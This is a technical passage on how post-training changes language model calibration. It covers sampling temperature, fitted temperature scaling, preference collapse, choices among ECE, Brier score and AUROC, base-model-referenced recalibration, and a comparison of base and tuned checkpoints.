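Sampling confidence is meaningless at a temperature of 0. The model's output is then fully deterministic, as *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) notes, so every sample gives the same answer and confidence is 100% on every question. ECE therefore equals one minus accuracy, and AUROC is 0.5. If a base model is right 60% of the time and its chat-tuned version 70%, their ECEs are 0.40 and 0.30. The chat-tuned model looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate.

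Low temperatures above 0 cause a milder version of the same problem. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), agreement between a forecasting model's samples fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, while accuracy stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of 1.6. A researcher who used agreement as the measure of confidence could therefore make the model look much more or less overconfident by changing the temperature. The model's stated confidence was much less sensitive to temperature, staying near 50% throughout. *HACK* (2025) similarly found more confident wrong answers in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, when it measured certainty by how much the samples differed in meaning.

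Unequal temperatures can make two identical models appear to differ in confidence. Suppose both models have the probabilities in the table's second row. If the researcher samples the base model at temperature 1 and leaves the chat-tuned model at a vendor default of 0.7, answer A will make up about 55% of the base model's samples and 67% of the chat-tuned model's. The chat-tuned model will look 12 percentage points more confident only because its temperature was lower.

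Token confidence usually avoids this problem because systems such as vLLM and OpenAI's API typically return log-probabilities calculated at a temperature of 1, whatever the sampling temperature (*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, 2025). But researchers can then unknowingly report token confidence at a temperature of 1 and sampling confidence at 0.7 for the same model.

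Sampling temperature also affects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compared a temperature fitted to data with the temperatures of 0.5 and 1 used in two influential earlier studies. They drew ten samples per question, grouped them by meaning and measured how spread out the groups were. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on SQuAD, where the model answers from a supplied passage, AUROC was 0.569 at a temperature of 1, 0.666 at 0.5 and 0.780 at the fitted temperature.

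When an answer has several tokens, software applies the temperature to each token separately instead of to the answer as a whole. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that lowering the temperature can then make outputs more varied. In their two-token example, the slightly more likely first token leads to a nearly even choice for the second, while the other first token leads to a nearly certain one. As the temperature falls, the model picks the more likely first token more often, so it faces the nearly even choice more often. It is unclear how often this happens in real models, but the possibility is a reason to test several temperatures instead of assuming that confidence rises steadily as temperature falls.

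### Sharpened probabilities can leave every answer unchanged

Post-training can have the same effect on a model's probabilities as lowering the temperature. Suppose a base model gives the four options on a question probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, and its top choice is right on 55% of such questions. If post-training multiplies every logit by 2.5, the top probability rises to 0.855, as in the table's last row. The model's top choice and accuracy stay the same, but it is now overconfident by about 30 points. Dividing the logits by 2.5 restores the original probabilities.

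Sharpening can nevertheless change which questions the model is most confident about. Suppose a second question has option probabilities of 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01. The model starts out more confident about this question than about the first (0.60 versus 0.55). After the logits are multiplied by 2.5, its confidence is 0.76 on the second question and 0.855 on the first, because the second question's one strong alternative keeps more of its probability than several weak ones do. With only two options, the order could not change, because confidence would depend only on the difference between the two logits.

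Correcting the temperature could remove some or all of the drop in AUROC after post-training, so the drop doesn't prove that the model has lost information about which answers are right.

### The RLHF model that one temperature largely repaired

Kadavath and colleagues made this kind of correction to their RLHF model by setting its temperature to 2.5. This single value largely fixed the calibration curves on three evaluations. They said the original miscalibration was unsurprising because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviours that earn the most reward. They also pointed to earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model at a lower temperature.

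One temperature worked on all three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly changed the scale of the model's probabilities. If it had distorted them differently for each kind of question, a single temperature would probably not have worked on all three. But Kadavath and colleagues described the test as a quick experiment, and they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that a temperature change couldn't correct.

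Good calibration after the correction also doesn't show that the model kept all its information, because a very high temperature would push it towards the uninformative 25% forecast described earlier. To rule out this loss, the researcher has to check that the corrected model separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the base model does.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model trained with RLVR stated confidences between 50% and 100% on medical exam questions. The researchers treated each figure as the probability of one of two outcomes, correct or incorrect, and fitted a temperature to these probabilities. The best value was about 47.9, which compressed the range to between 50% and 62%. This reduced the model's overconfidence but left its answers in the same order of confidence, so it did not help identify the wrong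 ones.

### How far a fitted temperature can correct confidence

To fit a temperature, researchers usually find the value of $T$ that minimises the average cross-entropy loss on the right answers to a set of questions kept out of the final test. Mattei and Loureiro show that, at this value, the average loss equals the loss expected if the model's probabilities were correct. An overconfident model has a higher loss than expected, and raising the temperature closes the gap. The two losses match only on average over the fitting questions, so the same temperature may not work for other kinds of questions.

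Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* how much calibration depends on the data used to fit the temperature. They tested four preference-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, fitting the temperature either to similar questions or to Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. The table gives the ECE of the chosen answer.

| Model | No correction | Fitted to multiple-choice questions | Fitted to Alpaca |
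|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

A temperature fitted to similar questions removed between about half and 87% of the error, but one fitted to Alpaca made two of the models worse. A researcher who had tried only Alpaca might have concluded that post-training had damaged Llama's probabilities beyond repair, even though a single well-chosen temperature could remove most of the error on these questions.

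The choice of fitting data also complicates the results of Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. Their method uses a small network to predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal state. On MMLU, it reduced the ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature reduced it only to 0.270. This difference may partly reflect the fitting data and the loss, rather than a need for different corrections for different answers. Xie and colleagues fitted both methods to a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4, where most tokens are ordinary prose and few are answers to factual questions. Their adaptive method also used a different loss, which pushes the model towards equal probabilities wherever its top token is wrong. With two other losses, the same kind of network reduced the ECE only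 to 0.149 and 0.226.

Lamb and colleagues found the reverse when they fitted both methods to the kind of questions they were testing. A single temperature generally gave better calibration and a higher AUROC than adaptive scaling, which they think overfits to filler words. Their test used sampling confidence in free-text answers, so it doesn't directly contradict the MMLU result, but it suggests that the single temperature did poorly in the earlier study partly because it was fitted to the wrong text.

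Adaptive scaling still helps show whether post-training removed information about which answers were right. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 47.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 47.4% would have a Brier score of 0.249. The model's uncorrected confidence scored worse, at 0.313, but adaptive scaling improved this to 0.227. Some of the information therefore survived post-training, although the added network may have used internal signals that the output probabilities didn't reflect. On TruthfulQA, the corrected score of 0.264 was still worse than the 0.218 of a constant forecast.

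These results cover only tuned models. Their base versions might also have needed a different temperature for each kind of question, so we can't attribute the poor transfer from Alpaca to post-training.

### Preference collapse and the limits of recalibration

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose a reason why preference tuning sharpens probabilities. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. A model that matched their preferences would give $y_w$ 70% of the probability shared by the two answers. In preference collapse, its share is larger:

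$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for an answer to prompt $x$, and the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

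If preference collapse multiplied every logit by the same amount, one temperature could undo it. Xiao and colleagues reduced ECE by 42% to 60% in the same four models with a temperature fitted to similar questions. For Llama 3.1 Tulu, this left an error of 0.113, about five times the 0.022 that Jin and colleagues later reported. Xiao and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised ECE, whereas Jin and colleagues describe minimising cross-entropy, and the tests probably differed in other ways. The error left after temperature correction is therefore a reliable measure of lost information only if the fitting method is the same.

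Xiao and colleagues then ask when calibration can be restored without losing accuracy. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model of a given design could reach. A model below this threshold is in what they call the calibratable regime and can in principle become perfectly calibrated while keeping its accuracy, whereas a model above it is in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable.

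Their experiments are consistent with this account. Light fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers reduced Llama 3.1 Tulu's ECE from 0.195 to 0.024 and raised its accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%. More intensive training on both questions and answers raised accuracy to 83.4%, but ECE was 0.090 even with a penalty for miscalibration. Xiao and colleagues conclude that preference-tuned models usually start in the calibratable regime, which would make their overconfidence reversible.

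The threshold is hard to use because nobody knows its value for a real model. It also applies only to what a network can learn, not to every possible correction. Even above the threshold, setting every confidence to the model's overall accuracy would bring ECE to zero, as in the earlier worked example.

The four models are also unrepresentative. Xiao and colleagues chose them because they were badly calibrated, and left out Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. The results show that severe overconfidence after preference tuning can often be repaired, but they don't show how common such overconfidence is.

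### Narrower outputs are not necessarily overconfident

Post-training also narrows the range of outputs a model is likely to produce. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured this with a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible choices for the next token. Tuned models typically had a branching factor two to five times smaller than base models. At the start of a response, tuning could reduce it by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2. This matters for letter probabilities because researchers usually read them at the start of the response.

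*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) found a similar narrowing in 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models used software tools or shopped on a simulated website, with up to 128 attempts per task. Both models in a pair used the same sampling temperature, 0.4 on one benchmark and 0.7 on the other two. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B on the shopping tasks.

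| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved in some attempts | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The post-trained models usually did better on a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models often solved more tasks at least once. Oh and colleagues' main measure of the benefit from repeated attempts was higher for the base model in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, because the base models had a special prompt and looser rules for reading their tool calls.

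This study measures coverage, or whether a model can find a solution in a given number of attempts. It doesn't measure calibration, because it never compares confidence with accuracy. A task counts as "never solved" whether the model gives the same wrong answer 128 times, which would mean high sampling confidence, or 128 different wrong answers, which would mean low confidence. Narrowing also doesn't harm calibration when the answers the model concentrates on are right often enough to justify it. The results make sharpening a plausible cause of overconfidence, but they don't show how much overconfidence it produces.

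### A temperature procedure for both models

Researchers can separate a change of scale from other damage by treating the base and chat-tuned models in the same way:

1. Use a temperature of 1 for both models in the main comparison, because this leaves the probabilities as training produced them. If the claim is about the assistant people actually use, report its default setting as an extra result.
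2. For sampling confidence, repeat the test at several temperatures, such as 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.3, and report accuracy and parse rate at each. Higher settings may be unusable. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 models and GPT-OSS-20B already produced more invalid outputs at 1.5.
3. Fit a separate temperature to each model on the same held-out questions, which should resemble the test questions, and minimise the same loss for both. The fitting set must include some wrong answers. If a model gets every question right, as Mattei and Loureiro point out, the best-fitting temperature is zero. Methods that fit the chat-tuned model to its base version without labelled answers are no substitute here, because they take the base model's confidence as the standard.
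4. Apply each temperature to new questions and report its value, along with ECE, Brier score and AUROC before and after the correction. For sampling confidence, this means drawing and grading new samples.

Correcting only the chat-tuned model would give it an advantage, since the base model may be miscalibrated too. Using the chat-tuned model's temperature for both would also skew the comparison, because it can distort confidences that are already well calibrated. In the first table, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a well-calibrated confidence of 0.55 to 0.366.

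If the two models have similar accuracy and their ECE, AUROC and Brier scores all become similar after the correction, post-training mainly changed the scale of the probabilities. If ECE becomes similar but the chat-tuned model still has a lower AUROC and a worse Brier score, its probabilities carry less information about which answers are right. If its ECE stays higher, a single temperature isn't enough to correct its calibration, and the researcher should check whether the remaining error is concentrated in particular subjects or types of question.

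## Scoring calibration when accuracy and answers differ

Post-training usually changes a model's answers, accuracy and confidence. A difference in ECE reflects all three changes, so a chat-tuned model can look better or worse calibrated than its base version even if post-training did not change its confidence.

### How accuracy moves ECE when confidence stays the same

If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, all its answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is the difference between 0.80 and its accuracy.

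| Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy, in points | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 70% | +10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 90% | −10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If both models give every answer 80% confidence, but the base model is right 60% of the time and the chat-tuned model 70%, post-training appears to have halved the calibration error even though the confidences haven't changed. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) warns that more accurate models can look better calibrated for this reason even when they are still highly overconfident. The Brier score also changes linearly with accuracy when confidence is fixed, and in this example it equals 0.64 minus 0.6 times the accuracy.

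For a user the improvement is real, because a confidence of 0.80 is less misleading when 70% of the answers are right. But it says nothing about whether training distorted the model's confidence. To find that out, researchers can start from signed overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, and split its change into two parts:

$$\Delta\,\text{overconfidence} = \Delta\,\text{confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}$$

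The tuned models in Huang and colleagues' results were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the base models. If confidence had stayed the same and no bin had become more accurate, an 11-point fall could have raised ECE by at most 0.11. The ECE ranges they report imply a rise of at least 0.165 in every pair, so lower accuracy alone can't explain the increase.

An older comparison by He and colleagues largely avoids the problem because the models it compared had nearly the same accuracy. They gave MMLU questions with five solved examples to the 33-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model and to Vicuna, a chat model built on it.

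| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 33B | 57.8% | 58.0% | +0.3 |
| Vicuna 33B | 58.6% | 76.3% | +17.7 |

Confidence rose by 18.3 points and accuracy by 0.9, so almost all of the change in overconfidence came from confidence. ECE is always at least the absolute value of signed overconfidence, so Vicuna's ECE is at least 0.177. Although their accuracies are similar, the models may have answered different questions correctly. At these accuracies, both could be right on as few as 16% of the questions.

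### Scoring the top answer or every option

On multiple-choice questions, some researchers score only the option the model ranks highest, and others score every option. Suppose a model always gives the four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, and its top choice is right 70% of the time. If we score only the top choice, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

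If we score every option, each question contributes four entries. One has a confidence of 0.90 and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 0.20. The other three have an average confidence of 0.033 and are right an average of 10% of the time, a gap of 0.067. The ECE is 1/4 × 0.20 + 3/4 × 0.067, or 0.10.

Both calculations use the same model and answers. For a model like this one, with $K$ options and a top answer that is overconfident by $g$, the all-option ECE is $2g/K$, so the two methods agree when there are two options. With the ten options of MMLU-Pro, a model that is overconfident by 20 points would have an all-option ECE of only 0.04.

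OpenAI (in its GPT-4 charts) and Sanz-Guerrero et al. score all four answer letters, while He et al. and Proskurina et al. score only the top answer. If GPT-4's errors followed the simple pattern above, its ECE of 0.074 would be about 0.15 by top-answer scoring. Real errors are less regular, so we can't convert published figures this way, and figures from papers that use different scoring methods aren't comparable.

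A model can be calibrated by top-answer ECE but not by all-option ECE. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, its top choice is right 70% of the time, and each of the others is right 10% of the time. Its top-answer ECE is zero, but its all-option ECE is 0.09 because it puts too much probability on its second choice.

*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) found such disagreements in real models. It compared base and tuned versions of seven models without solved examples, using top-answer ECE and static calibration error (SCE). SCE covers every option but bins each answer letter separately, then averages over the letters, so it can detect a bias towards one letter that pooled scoring would miss. If a model gives every option 25%, but A is right 40% of the time, B and C 25% each, and D 10%, the errors cancel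 in the pooled score and SCE is 0.075.

When Oh and Hwang scored the text of each option, ECE fell after tuning in some cases, including OLMo 7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, and Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU. In those cases, SCE rose or hardly changed. When they used the probabilities of the answer letters, SCE rose for every model and task.

Oh and Hwang conclude that post-training consistently harms calibration under stricter analysis. Scoring every option catches more kinds of error. However, they chose to focus on SCE after seeing it rise consistently, and it fell slightly in four cases when they measured confidence by each option's least likely token. The result is good evidence about letter probabilities but weaker evidence about calibration in general.

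Researchers also vary the bins, as with the adaptive bins mentioned earlier. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes a root-mean-square error that penalises large gaps more heavily. These choices can change the score considerably. For Gemma 3 12B's chat version on MMLU, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.237 and an adaptive error of 0.359 from the same outputs.

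### Fitting a temperature where the models agree

Some researchers use the base model as a reference for correcting the chat-tuned one, and their methods are useful for seeing what happens when the two give different answers. He et al. used five held-out questions per task to fit a temperature that brought the option probabilities of Llama 2 70B Chat as close as possible to those of its base model. This lowered ECE in 49 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

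Luo and colleagues found that fitting the chat-tuned model's temperature to the base model on every question can make the chat-tuned model underconfident. Suppose the base model prefers B and gives options A to D probabilities of 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.10, while the chat-tuned model prefers A and gives them 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Raising the temperature brings the chat-tuned model's probability for A closer to the base model's 0.10. But temperature can't change the model's first choice, so A stays above 0.25, the equal share it would reach only at infinite temperature. Questions like this raise the fitted temperature, which lowers the model's confidence on all the other questions.

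A finite temperature can fit best even when the base model gives the chat-tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability, although Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature is always infinite in that case. For example, if the chat-tuned model gives A 0.50 and B 0.48, and the base model gives A 0.20 and B 0.78, a temperature of 1 fits much better than an infinite one, which would give every option an equal share. In practice, disagreement between the models can still push the temperature up. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat only to questions where the models disagreed, it kept rising during the fit.

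Matching the base model's confidence also doesn't account for any change in accuracy. If a calibrated base model is right 62% of the time and the chat-tuned model is right 65% of the time, a chat-tuned model with the same confidence as the base model is underconfident by three percentage points.

They solve this by fitting the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. The method needs no labelled answers. The table gives its results for the chat version of Gemma 3 12B, averaged over the MMLU subjects.

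| Correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.235 |
| Temperature fitted to labelled answers | 0.097 | 0.159 |
| Temperature fitted where the models agree | 0.086 | 0.154 |

The labelled method did slightly worse, but it had only each subject's small validation set to learn from, so this doesn't mean that labels are useless. The unlabelled method's success doesn't show that a chat-tuned model has kept its own base model's calibration, because the method also worked with other developers' base models. Luo and colleagues used three much smaller ones to correct GPT-4o on medical exam questions, and ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080.

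Averaging ECE over separate subjects also keeps the corrected figures high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, with 20 in each of five bins. Accuracy in each bin will typically differ from confidence by about eight points by chance, so the model's ECE will be about 0.08. With 10,000 questions it would be below 0.01. Sample size hardly affects the ECE of a model that is overconfident by 20 points in every bin, because chance errors above and below 20 points mostly cancel. Small samples therefore raise a well-calibrated base model's ECE while leaving an overconfident chat model's about the same, which understates the difference between them.

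### Confidence in another model's answer

*BaseCal* extends the use of a base model to free-form answers. The chat-tuned model answers each question with five solved examples in its prompt. The base model then processes the same prompt and answer, and the new confidence is the average probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. In the earlier *Frankenstein* example, probabilities of 0.60 for "Mary" and 0.90 for "Shelley" would give a confidence of 0.75.

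The researchers tested the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B on five question sets, including WebQuestions (factual questions) and SQuAD without its supporting passages. Another language model graded the free-form answers, and its grades differed from those of human graders on one of 100 checked answers. The table compares the ECE of the chat-tuned model's token confidence in its answers with that of the base model's confidence in the same answers.

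| Questions | Llama, own | Llama, base | Qwen, own | Qwen, base | OLMo, own | OLMo, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.027 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.440 | 0.230 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.449 | 0.198 | 0.364 | 0.159 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.601 | 0.322 | 0.446 | 0.213 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.257 | 0.039 | 0.247 | 0.047 |

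Average ECE fell 56%, from 0.370 to 0.164. The new average was also 43% below the average ECE for the models' stated confidence (0.287).

This design is useful mainly because the base and chat-tuned models score the same answers. Their accuracy is therefore identical, and lost knowledge or changed answers can't explain the difference in ECE. But the chat-tuned model picked the answers, so it tends to be more confident in them. A fairer test would also have both models score the base model's answers. If the chat-tuned model were more confident on both sets, the choice of answers could not explain its higher confidence.

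The base model's score measures how likely the base model was to write the chat-tuned model's answer. A low score for "Mary Shelley" may mean that the base model would have answered "Bram Stoker", or it may only reflect unusual wording. We can use the score as a second opinion on the chat-tuned model's answer, but it doesn't measure how well calibrated the base model is about its own answers. Even as a second opinion, it was poorly calibrated on Natural Questions and SQuAD, with an ECE between 0.21 and 0.32.

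*BaseCal* also includes a version that needs less compute, which uses a linear function to estimate the base model's final internal state from the chat-tuned model's. Its average ECE was 0.186, almost as good as running the base model itself. *BaseCal* concludes that post-training doesn't entirely erase the information needed for calibration. That seems right, though the function was trained on the base model's internal states, so the chat-tuned model may not use this information when it produces its own probabilities.

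### A scoring plan

The main scores should cover only the questions that both models answered in a usable form. Researchers shouldn't equalise accuracy by discarding some of the better model's right answers, because this lowers its accuracy at every level of confidence and would make even a calibrated model look overconfident.

The study should report each model's accuracy, average confidence and signed overconfidence alongside ECE. Scoring only the top answer suits a claim about the answers users receive, while scoring every option suits a claim about the whole set of probabilities. The study should say which method it used, how many bins it used and whether it rescaled the probabilities.

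The study should also report AUROC and the Brier score. Because the Brier score depends on accuracy, researchers should compare it with the score of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy. A Brier score of 0.19 is 19% lower than the constant forecast's score for a model that is right 62% of the time, but only 16% lower for one that is right 65% of the time.

The study should then split the results by whether the two models gave the same answer. Free-form answers count as the same if they have the same meaning. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 questions.

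| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with the same answer | Base | 70% | 66% | −4 |
| 800 with the same answer | Chat-tuned | 70% | 82% | +12 |
| 200 with different answers | Base | 30% | 46% | +16 |
| 200 with different answers | Chat-tuned | 45% | 62% | +17 |
| All 1,000 | Base | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| All 1,000 | Chat-tuned | 65% | 78% | +13 |

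Where the two models' answers match, their accuracy is the same, so the 16-point rise in overconfidence comes entirely from higher confidence. AUROC is easiest to compare here, because both models have the same right and wrong answers. Where the answers differ, confidence also rose by 16 points, but accuracy rose by 15, so overconfidence hardly changed.

The base model in this example is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall, but it looks underconfident on questions where the two models agree and overconfident on questions where they differ. This is normal, because an answer is more likely to be right when both models give it. Within each group, researchers should therefore compare the two models' gaps between confidence and accuracy with each other, not with zero.

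Each difference between the models' scores needs a confidence interval, and a paired bootstrap is a simple way to get one. The researcher draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' results for every question drawn. They recalculate the difference in each score, repeat the process several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If the data include several paraphrases or samples of a question, these should be drawn together.

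Pairing matters because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. Suppose confidence minus correctness has a standard deviation of 0.45 for each model. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in overconfidence is 2.0 points if we treat the models as independent, but 1.1 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.7. The bootstrap works well for signed overconfidence but is less reliable for ECE, because resampling adds to the chance error that already inflates ECE in small samples.

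Variation between prompts needs to be reported separately. Luo and colleagues' error bars for MMLU show the spread over five prompt wordings, so they don't include the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions.

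## Comparing checkpoints from each training stage

The scoring plan can show how much calibration changed between a base model and its chat-tuned version, but identifying which training stage changed it requires the checkpoints in between. Suppose a model's overconfidence is 0 points after pretraining, 3 after SFT, 14 after preference tuning and 12 after RLVR. Testing only the base and final models would show a 12-point rise, but not that preference tuning added 11 points and RLVR removed 2.

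### Checking that checkpoints share a lineage

Subtracting one stage from the next makes sense only if the developer trained each checkpoint from the one before it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used one such series, the base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct versions of OLMo 2 7B, to study how well models keep track of paired words. For other models, researchers should make these checks:

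- Find the exact parent in the model's documentation. Mistral has released more than one version of its 7B base model, so the family name isn't enough.
- Confirm that the checkpoints have the same architecture and the same vocabulary, apart from any tokens added for chat.
- Compare the weights. A tuned model's weights are usually much closer to its parent's than to those of a separately trained model. They shouldn't be identical, either. Ravulapalli and Chadha left Pythia 2.8B out of their pretraining comparison because of duplicate weights.

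A weight comparison can confirm that two models are related, but it can't reveal an unpublished training stage between them.

### Why next-token loss should produce calibration

The largest study of calibration across base and tuned models is *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple. They used sampling confidence, grouped the model's answers by meaning, and counted the model as right if the most common answer matched the reference.

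Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make this confidence accurate, even though no one trains the model to measure it. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting all its wordings, but on such questions that answer is right only 60% of the time. We could multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by a factor $e^{\tau}$ and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. If $c$ is the top answer's total probability, each of its wordings $z$ would then have the probability

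$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{\tau}\,p(z \mid x)}{1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 0$, the slope of the average loss with respect to $\tau$ is confidence minus accuracy, or 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. This is positive, so the loss falls if we make $\tau$ negative. The loss is lowest when the factor is about 0.64, which brings the confidence down to 0.60 and lowers the loss by 0.023 per question.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's top answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss, even when the factor varies with the model's confidence. The proof resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about the slope of the loss, but it covers every level of confidence and concerns the meaning of an answer.

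Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining should already have made any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. They contrast this with image classifiers, which developers often keep training after the held-out loss starts to rise, and which are sometimes severely overconfident.

The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can make it one token at a time. To make "Mary Shelley" less likely, the model has to change the probabilities of the name's first tokens, so it must represent how likely it is to reach that answer before it writes anything. It probably does this for a short factual question, but for a mathematics problem that it solves step by step, it may not do so until it has finished. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when base models answer directly, but not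 when they reason first.

SFT uses the same loss, so a supervised model can also be well calibrated, provided that the test questions resemble its training data. Methods that maximise a reward offer no such assurance. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions where answer A is right and questions where B is right, and A is right 60% of the time. Next-token loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.60. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, and $p$ is the probability of A, the expected reward is

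$$0.6p + 0.4(1 - p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

The model earns the most at $p = 1$, when it always answers A. Its sampling confidence is then 100% and its accuracy is 60%.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, give the best possible model under such a penalty as

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives A 60% and $\beta$ is 0.1, A's probability rises to 92%. The penalty limits the overconfidence without removing it.

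### What more than 650 evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The model answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. They used text-matching rules to extract most of the mathematics answers, and Qwen3 14B to extract the sentence answers and group the factual answers by meaning. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

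Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they gave a phrase or a sentence. Even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

To test the proposed mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. Across 15 combinations of model and answer style on GSM8K, calibration was worse where this prediction was less accurate. The poor cases were those with step-by-step reasoning and the smallest model answering in sentences. Because the test doesn't depend on which answers are correct, it makes the theory easier to refute. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a miscalibrated base model by arguing that the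 questions were unlike its training data.

The comparison between base and tuned models is less controlled. Both received five examples, but the tuned models received them in their chat template with explicit formatting instructions, so the prompt may account for some of the difference.

Some of the most extreme results may also come from how answers were extracted. On OpenMathInstruct-2, base Qwen3 8B had calibration errors of 0.017 and 0.031 when it answered directly, whereas the tuned version's error was as high as 0.947. For an error that large, a model must be almost fully confident and almost always wrong. For one-word answers, the researchers discarded replies whose first line was longer than 15 characters. Qwen3 can start a reply with a short marker line before it reasons. If the extraction rules took that line as the answer, all 50 samples would have given the same wrong answer.

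The most useful result for separating the stages comes from three models in one lineage: the base model Mistral 7B v0.1, a Zephyr model made from it by SFT, and a second Zephyr model made by applying DPO after SFT. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This supports the preference-tuning account for sampling confidence, but the lineage has only one training run per stage, and other DPO data or settings might harm calibration less.

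### Base models become underconfident when they reason

Step-by-step reasoning made the base models underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems, partly because of how the method scores answers. Suppose 20 of a model's 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 30 are scattered over many wrong ones. The right answer is still the most common, so the model counts as correct, but its confidence is only 40%. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often made up a small share of the attempts.

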